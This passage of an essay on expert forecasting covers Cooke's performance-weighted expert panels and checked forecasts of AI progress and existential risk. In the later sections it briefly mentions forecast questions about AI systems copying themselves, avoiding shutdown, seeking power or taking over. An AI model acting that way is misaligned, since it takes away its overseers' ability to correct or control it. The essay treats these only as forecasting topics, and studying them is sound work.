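where Σ means adding up the four ranges, and an empty range adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge. If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as T. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected shares this badly through bad luck.

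Here are four possible records with ten seeds:

| Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 | 0.003 |

The expert in the third row is overconfident. About one true answer in ten should fall outside her outer values, but six did. For the expert in the last row, only one did, but every true answer was below her median, so she consistently guesses too high.

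The expert in the second row may be underconfident, with ranges so wide that they never miss. Her score would fall below 0.05 only after nearly forty seed questions with the same pattern. A low score on ten seed questions therefore means that an expert's ranges missed too often or that her guesses were mostly too high or mostly too low, and the method hardly detects underconfidence.

### Information and weights

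An expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background scale that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of 10% at each end. An expert's information score for the question is Σ p ln(p/r), summed over her four ranges, where r is the fraction of the scale that a range occupies. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

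The analyst averages the information scores over the questions and multiplies the result by the calibration score. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) report that information scores usually vary by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores vary by several powers of ten. The expert in the first row of the table has over 300 times the calibration score of the overconfident expert in the third, who therefore can't make up the difference with narrow ranges.

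An expert's weight is proportional to this product, but experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. The theory required a cut-off but did not determine its value. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the usual solution. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores the resulting weighted panel on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the best score. Some practitioners prefer a cut-off low enough that every expert gets some weight.

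The panel's forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, not of the three values each expert gives. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the distributions keeps both ranges as possibilities, while averaging the end points would give 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the North American Great Lakes would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. Because nobody can observe the lakes without those species, the 13 seed questions were about figures the government had not yet published, such as the commercial catch and spending on sport fishing in 2006. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about two billionths to 0.45, and two experts received all the weight. Those two experts' combined median estimates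 were similar to those of the whole panel with equal weights, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

A good score on those seed questions suggests that an expert knows how uncertain to be about the lakes as they are. It is weaker evidence that she can judge what the lakes would have been like without the invaders.

### How individuals and panels score

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. If all the experts had been calibrated and the seed questions independent, about 304 would have scored above 0.05. In a later set of 49 studies with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters scored below 0.05.

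Equally weighted averages of the same experts' answers did much better, scoring above 0.05 in 32 of the 33 studies. The exception was the Great Lakes study, at 0.044, which makes it an unusually favourable example for performance weights. Averaging probably helps because overconfident experts often disagree, so their narrow ranges cover different parts of the scale and the average is much wider than any of them. Simple averaging therefore removes much of the overconfidence without any seed questions.

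Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of the panel and scored the resulting imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times for every panel. If the real experts had been equally good, shuffling would have made no systematic difference. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such panels. Shuffling can lower the average because it spreads the worst answers among more experts, and a few bad misses can ruin an otherwise good score.

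This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others across the seed questions in a single study. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in a fifth of panels, the experts may be about equally good or equally bad.

### Testing the weights on other seeds

Because the answers to the target questions rarely become known, researchers test the weighted panels on the seeds, using some to calculate the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the 33 studies, using 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights. They tried every possible selection, so a study with ten seeds was tested with all 45 ways of choosing eight.

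Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, using the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would occur about one time in a thousand. In the later set of studies, performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49.

The advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-back seeds was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Narrower ranges are useful if they are still about right, but performance weights offer little over equal weights to someone who only wants a panel that isn't overconfident.

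The test may also favour performance weights. When only two seeds are held back, even a badly overconfident panel may get both right. Colson and Cooke reply that this weakness applies equally to both methods. But when a test is worse at detecting poor calibration, the product of the two scores depends more on information, on which performance weights do better. When half of the seeds were held back, performance weights scored higher in 22 of the 33 studies, a less impressive margin.

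Testing performance weights on the same seed questions used to set them can greatly overstate how well they perform. In the Great Lakes study, performance weights had a combined score more than ten times that of equal weights on those questions. On the held-back seed questions, their advantage was about 2%.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes early comparisons for using the same seeds to set and test the weights, and for judging the result by the formula behind the weights. Testing on seeds held back from the weighting addresses only the first criticism. The distance between the panels' medians and the true answers is one measure that doesn't depend on the formula. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted panel's and 1.46 times as large as the equally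 weighted panel's. The equally weighted panel's typical error was therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted panel's. These predictions appear to come from the same seeds that set the weights.

### The dispute with Clemen

Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the weights encourage experts to report their honest beliefs on each question. Cooke's scoring rewards honesty only over large sets of questions. For instance, an expert could give enormous ranges for nine questions and an absurd range for the tenth, so that she misses one in ten, as a calibrated expert would expect to. Her information score would suffer, but her calibration score might be excellent.

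Cooke replied that rewarding single answers is a different goal from finding people whose probabilities match the frequencies. In his example, two forecasters use the same probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when the second gives one above 50%, it always rains. The calibrated forecaster has the worse Brier score, 0.168 against 0.083.

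Cooke uses this to argue against judging experts by such scores, but a method that gives the second forecaster no weight makes no use of her perfect ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

Clemen also questioned whether the weights work on new questions. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke instead split the seeds in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

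Clemen's method does seem biased against performance weights, because removing a seed question always shifts weight towards the experts who judged it badly, and the panel is then tested on that question. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and their weights depend on how likely their forecasts make the observed tosses. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and the panel gives tails a 50% chance. If a researcher removes one tail to test the panel on it, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the panel gives tails only a 32% chance.

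The evidence from splitting the seeds is therefore more convincing, although Cooke's 26 comparisons come from only 13 panels and aren't fully independent. Cooke is also an author of much of the favourable research, which is a reason to want more tests by others. He has made the data public so that others can run them. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) faults Bolger and Rowe for using none of these data in their critical evaluation.

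### Few seeds and related seeds

Most of the 33 studies had only about ten seed questions, and removing one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Even a perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two such experts could easily score 0.2 and 0.8. If their information scores were equal, the second would get four times the first's weight by chance.

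A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which had known answers. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 seed questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% of the total, depending on which three questions were left out.

The choice of seeds matters as much as their number, and the best seeds resemble the target questions. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict how well they judge their own field. This fits Keren's account of related items and the limited transfer of calibration training.

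However, seeds similar to the targets are often similar to each other too. They may cover the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can move all the answers together. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that such seeds can make calibrated experts look miscalibrated. In its simulations, the standard score led to the rejection of up to 68% of calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. The economist whose ten recession forecasts all depended on one oil shock faces the same problem.

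Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each additional question of the same kind adds less information. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, then no matter how many are used, they carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

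Related seeds probably don't explain most of the experts' failures. A simple version of Calleo's correction divides T by the ratio of actual to effective seeds, which was about 1.6 in those three studies. An expert who gave the usual three values and scored below 0.005 would still score below 0.05 after this correction. But the correction can change the weights considerably. For example, it would raise the score of the overconfident expert in the earlier table from 0.002 to about 0.025.

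### Selecting judges without training them

Colson and Cooke avoid the word "calibration" for their score because engineers take it to mean that someone adjusts the experts' answers, as one would adjust an instrument. The analyst doesn't adjust an overconfident expert's ranges, however narrow, and only decides how much weight to give them. Studies usually include some instruction in probability beforehand, but the weights would work the same way without it.

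Selecting experts avoids the main difficulty with calibration training, which is getting people to apply a lesson to new questions. Cooke's method requires only that people who are well calibrated on the seed questions are also well calibrated on the target questions. The Good Judgment Project also relied on good performance persisting when it chose its superforecasters, though it had far more forecasts to judge them by.

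But selecting experts by score can't yield a well-calibrated one if the panel has none. In about a fifth of the 33 studies, no expert had a calibration score above 0.05. In one of these, a panel of four, the method gave all the weight to an expert who scored 0.03, while an equally weighted average of the four scored 0.37 on the same questions. An analyst can avoid this by checking both combinations before choosing one.

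### Panels on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use structured panels to estimate risks from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts how the capabilities of language models would change each quantity in a model of a particular risk. It uses a four-step question format designed to reduce overconfidence, includes simple calibration exercises for the experts, and brings in experienced forecasters to question the experts' reasoning. These steps are meant to improve the estimates themselves, whereas Cooke's weights determine how much each estimate counts.

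*Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies the use of language models in place of human panels, cites Cooke's performance weighting as part of standard practice in high-stakes fields. Such substitutes are difficult to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against ground truth a "key unresolved challenge". It adds that groups of human experts disagree about AI risks, so their estimates are also an uncertain standard for the models.

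An analyst who found suitable seed questions could use Cooke's method to weight the experts on an AI risk panel, but the weights would help only if experts who judge near-term AI developments well also judge the larger risks well. Colson and Cooke think the method suits quantities that one could measure in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They also caution that when an outcome depends heavily on human behavior, there may be no predictive expertise to measure.

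## Forecasts of AI progress that have been checked

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants forecast many developments that would be settled within a few years and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Three years later, researchers could check whether those with the best short-term records leaned towards one view of the extinction risk. This was a partial test of whether people who judge near-term AI developments well also judge the larger risks well.

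### The tournament and its estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had top records in earlier tournaments. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants went through four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. A correct forecast of extinction can't be rewarded, so most of the money was for other things, such as persuading people, forecasting smaller disasters and predicting what other participants would say.

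A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The table shows each group's median estimates for 2100. Its first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
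| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, and the outcome won't settle the disagreement either. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the experts 97%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only about 51 to 49.

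The estimates may depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

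The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was worried about AI, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and that many superforecasters took recent progress for the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. In effect, they were using the poor record of past enthusiasm about AI as a base rate.

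### What happened by mid-2025

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 38 settled questions out of 172. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI systems then achieved. MATH tests mathematics, MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
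|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. It is less clear how strongly this favours the experts, because the four results weren't independent: the same advances in language models lay behind them all. If we treat each group as one forecaster and assume independence anyway, the superforecasters gave the whole set a probability of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, which favours the experts by 65 to 1. If the advances were instead bound to produce all four results or none, each group's probability for the set would be its probability for the least likely result, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, which favours the experts by less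 than 4 to 1.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts had expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Some of their success on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right for AI.

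Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

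Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

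### Short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants were neither all worried about AI nor all unworried. If they had agreed, an outsider would have had some reason to share their view. Neither side can therefore use the 38 questions to dismiss the other as poor forecasters.

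The test could easily have missed a real connection between short-term forecasting skill and beliefs about long-term risks, so the result does not show that this skill is useless for judging those risks. With 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with beliefs about AI risk, and luck produced three-quarters of the variation in scores, the expected correlation in the data would be 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The narrow range of skill makes a connection even harder to detect, because if participants are nearly equal in ability, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, which is unrelated to their beliefs about extinction.

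A bigger difficulty is that the participants most and least concerned about AI mostly agreed about the near future. The researchers found surprisingly little disagreement between them on 45 shorter-run indicators, and the outcomes can't show who forecasts better when both groups predicted the same thing. The settled questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so someone could score well with no particular insight into AI.

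*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were strongly concerned about AI gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that this happens because people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback.

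Forecasts that are ordinary for 2024 but alarming for 2100 could be direct evidence that confidence drifts when nobody can check it, but they could also come from someone who expects AI to be harmless until it becomes very capable and dangerous after that. The drift could also affect either side, since a superforecaster who puts extinction from AI at 0.38% faces no more risk of embarrassment than an expert who says 3%.

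A good forecasting record on other subjects doesn't show whose AI forecasts to trust either, because forecasters with such records disagree widely. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by the same date. The two questions differ, and only 13 people made the first estimate, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold gap.

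### Feedback within weeks

The tournament's participants waited up to three years for their results, but AI forecasters now often wait a few weeks. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute asks the panel new questions every month.

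In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

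The error was smaller than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each problem counted for nearly seven percentage points. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to those that some AI system could already solve. The experts were still wrong about the score, which they had been asked to forecast, but a result that depends on a few problems is weak evidence about the pace of AI in general.

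In spring 2026 the panel forecast a better-known measure, the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time, or 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

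The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the median expert gave 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' two medians imply a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. From 2019 to 2025, the corresponding 50% horizon had doubled nearly twice a year. The superforecasters gave 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Medians of separate answers don't necessarily represent any one person's view, and some panelists may have had good reasons to expect slower progress. But most of the panel still expected slower progress than simple extrapolation implied, even though extrapolation had done at least as well as individual judgment in the 2022 tournament.

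### Grading a scenario

People who expected very fast progress have also had their forecasts checked. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo had already written an essay in 2021 forecasting the five years to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that essay was right about nearly everything, although American chip export controls and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy both came about two years or more earlier than he predicted. His record deserves some discount because he became known for it, and less successful essays from 2021 have presumably been forgotten.

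In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concludes that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
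| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The grade of 65% depends on how one combines the results. The average over individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories. The result for the time horizon also depends on which version counts as the forecast. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a central version of the model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

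One important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research, could not be checked against a settled outcome. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored it as behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025. METR had since run a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it wished it had better estimates.

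In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

Even favourable grades can't show whether Lifland and Kokotajlo are calibrated, because the scenario gives a single path without probabilities. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that each detail makes the whole less likely. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Progress at 65% of the expected speed may be well within the range that a calibrated forecaster would have given.

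The grading does help with revising forecasts. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### Whether forecasters have corrected themselves

The errors went in both directions. The 2022 tournament and the expert panel underestimated AI progress, while the AI 2027 scenario mostly overestimated it. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, above the actual 81%, but predicted only half of the leading companies' combined revenue. Public enthusiasts often did badly. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the retrospective *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also lists a commentator who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI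 model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, although one miss at 60% is no evidence of overconfidence.

A forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. If she expects next month's news to raise her estimate, she should raise it now. A long run of surprises in one direction therefore suggests that she is correcting too little each time. Results on a coding test in the winter were higher than the panel's experts had expected, and a few months later most of a year's expected growth in the time horizon happened in under three weeks. This looks like undercorrection, but two surprises are too few to be sure.

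The panel has slowly raised its estimates on a broader question, how important AI will be by 2040. It answered in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, whereas four months of paid argument in 2022 had hardly narrowed the gap on extinction. Visible progress may persuade people better than argument does, or people may find it easier to agree about importance than about extinction.

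Superforecasters also seem to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work that people do, much sooner than they used to. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2047 if that happened. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2047. The 2026 definition covered only non-physical work and was easier to meet, so the change in definition may explain part of the difference.

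*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) examines whether shorter expert timelines reflect evidence or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. A survey published in 2018 had a median date of 2061, and Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had 2047. A habit of placing AGI a fixed number of years away can't explain that change, because it would have made the date later. But 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and the panel's expert median of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. The people and definitions differ, so this may be a coincidence. If the date kept moving a year later every year, that would be a sign that experts are not learning from results.

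Forecasters who follow AI most closely have made larger revisions, in both directions. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project's median date for full automation of coding had moved three to five years later than in April. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes more of this change to improvements in the forecasting model than to new evidence. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier. Forecasts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, followed a similar course. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of very early automation because progress had not been unusually fast, and *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later reported that two successive rounds of models had exceeded expectations.

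These reversals could mean that the forecasters overreacted to each batch of news, or that the news really did change direction. If the AI Futures Project had only compared its model's forecasts with outcomes, it would have had little reason to move its median by years in 2025. Most of what it learned was about flaws in its own reasoning, which benchmark results would not have corrected.

### When the tests and the trend change

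Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) how she revised a forecast within about a month of making it. On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she came to expect more than 100 hours by December, over two and a half times her earlier 80th percentile.

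The measurement alone hardly justified so large a change. METR's 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the six to seven hours that a model on the old trend would have reached. Cotra's other reasons were that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people over eight hours, and that AI agents had written browsers and compilers that would take people weeks or months. She also thought METR might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure models through the end of the year. If so, nobody will be able to say with confidence whether her January or February forecast was better.

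She doubts the measure will keep its meaning. A one-hour task usually has to be done by one person in one go, but a year-long project is often a collection of shorter tasks that a team can share. An AI agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much longer projects by dividing them up, and its horizon in hours could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

Keren's idea of related items explains why changing tests limit what forecasters of AI progress learn from their errors. A weather forecaster can apply what she learned from last winter's errors to this winter because rain still means the same thing. Someone who learns that she underestimates AI models' scores on one test may find that models have nearly reached its maximum score, and that the next test is harder in an unfamiliar way. She gets quick and frequent feedback, but much of it is about questions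 she won't have to forecast again.

Long-range models of AI progress can also fail because of one quantity that seemed minor. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI could transform the economy, partly from how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. In a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and computing prices, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Over five years, that produces a 240-fold gain instead of a less than fourfold one. She based her figure mainly on research on an image-recognition task where the easy improvements had already been made. Cotra had said she was least certain about this part of the estimate, so she ranked her confidence correctly even though the number was badly wrong.

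Almost all of this feedback concerns how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. Another reader of the AI 2027 grades observed that the scenario's claims about alignment, whether AI systems will pursue the goals that people intend, can't be graded in the same way until something goes badly wrong. Those claims matter at least as much to the estimates of extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to only about 1%. Even if benchmark results since then had persuaded them that AGI was coming, most of their disagreement with the experts would have remained.

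## Substitutes for feedback on AI outcomes that have never happened

Researchers can score most forecasts of AI progress within a few years, but not forecasts of an AI catastrophe. These forecasts also lack the similar past cases and agreed base rate that help weather forecasters learn how sure to be. AI systems have never taken over the world or killed most people, and there is no agreement on which other events to compare such a catastrophe with. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) lists comparisons people have tried, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, and argues that none of them helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, so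 anyone who looks back will see a history in which humanity survived, however high the risk was.

Learning from comparable cases would also require many of them. If something happens in 1% of cases, the chance of never seeing it in n cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 300. At a rate of 0.12%, n must reach about 2,500.

### Near-term questions that should change people's minds

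One substitute is to find questions that will be answered within a few years and whose answers should change estimates of the risk. These questions concern warning signs of a catastrophe or steps towards one, whereas seed questions resemble the target question.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions, which it calls cruxes, in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated how likely an "existential catastrophe" was by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

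The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Only part of this small change was due to argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

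A crux can matter a lot to someone and still have a low expected effect. In one of the institute's examples, a person puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25% and gives a particular event a 20% chance. If the event happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The institute rates such a question as only about 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. She will probably learn little, because the event that would cut her estimate by three-quarters is unlikely.

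The two possible estimates must also have a weighted average equal to her present one, and they do: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The institute points out that if a single question were likely to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

The groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were therefore weak cruxes, even though forecasters now get the most feedback on them. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

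Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, of a group of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. If the sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100, a few uneventful years before 2030 would be weak evidence about which group is right.

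Their starting assumptions also differed. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group had in mind the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests exploring such differences by taking another person's breakdown of the problem and filling in one's own probabilities. This can show two people where they disagree, but not which of them is right.

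In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better cruxes. Each interviewee described events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The table shows how informative some of the questions were, as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

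| Question | Informativeness |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems deprive many people in a country of money, votes, movement or similar rights | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning by 2030 | 1.68% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
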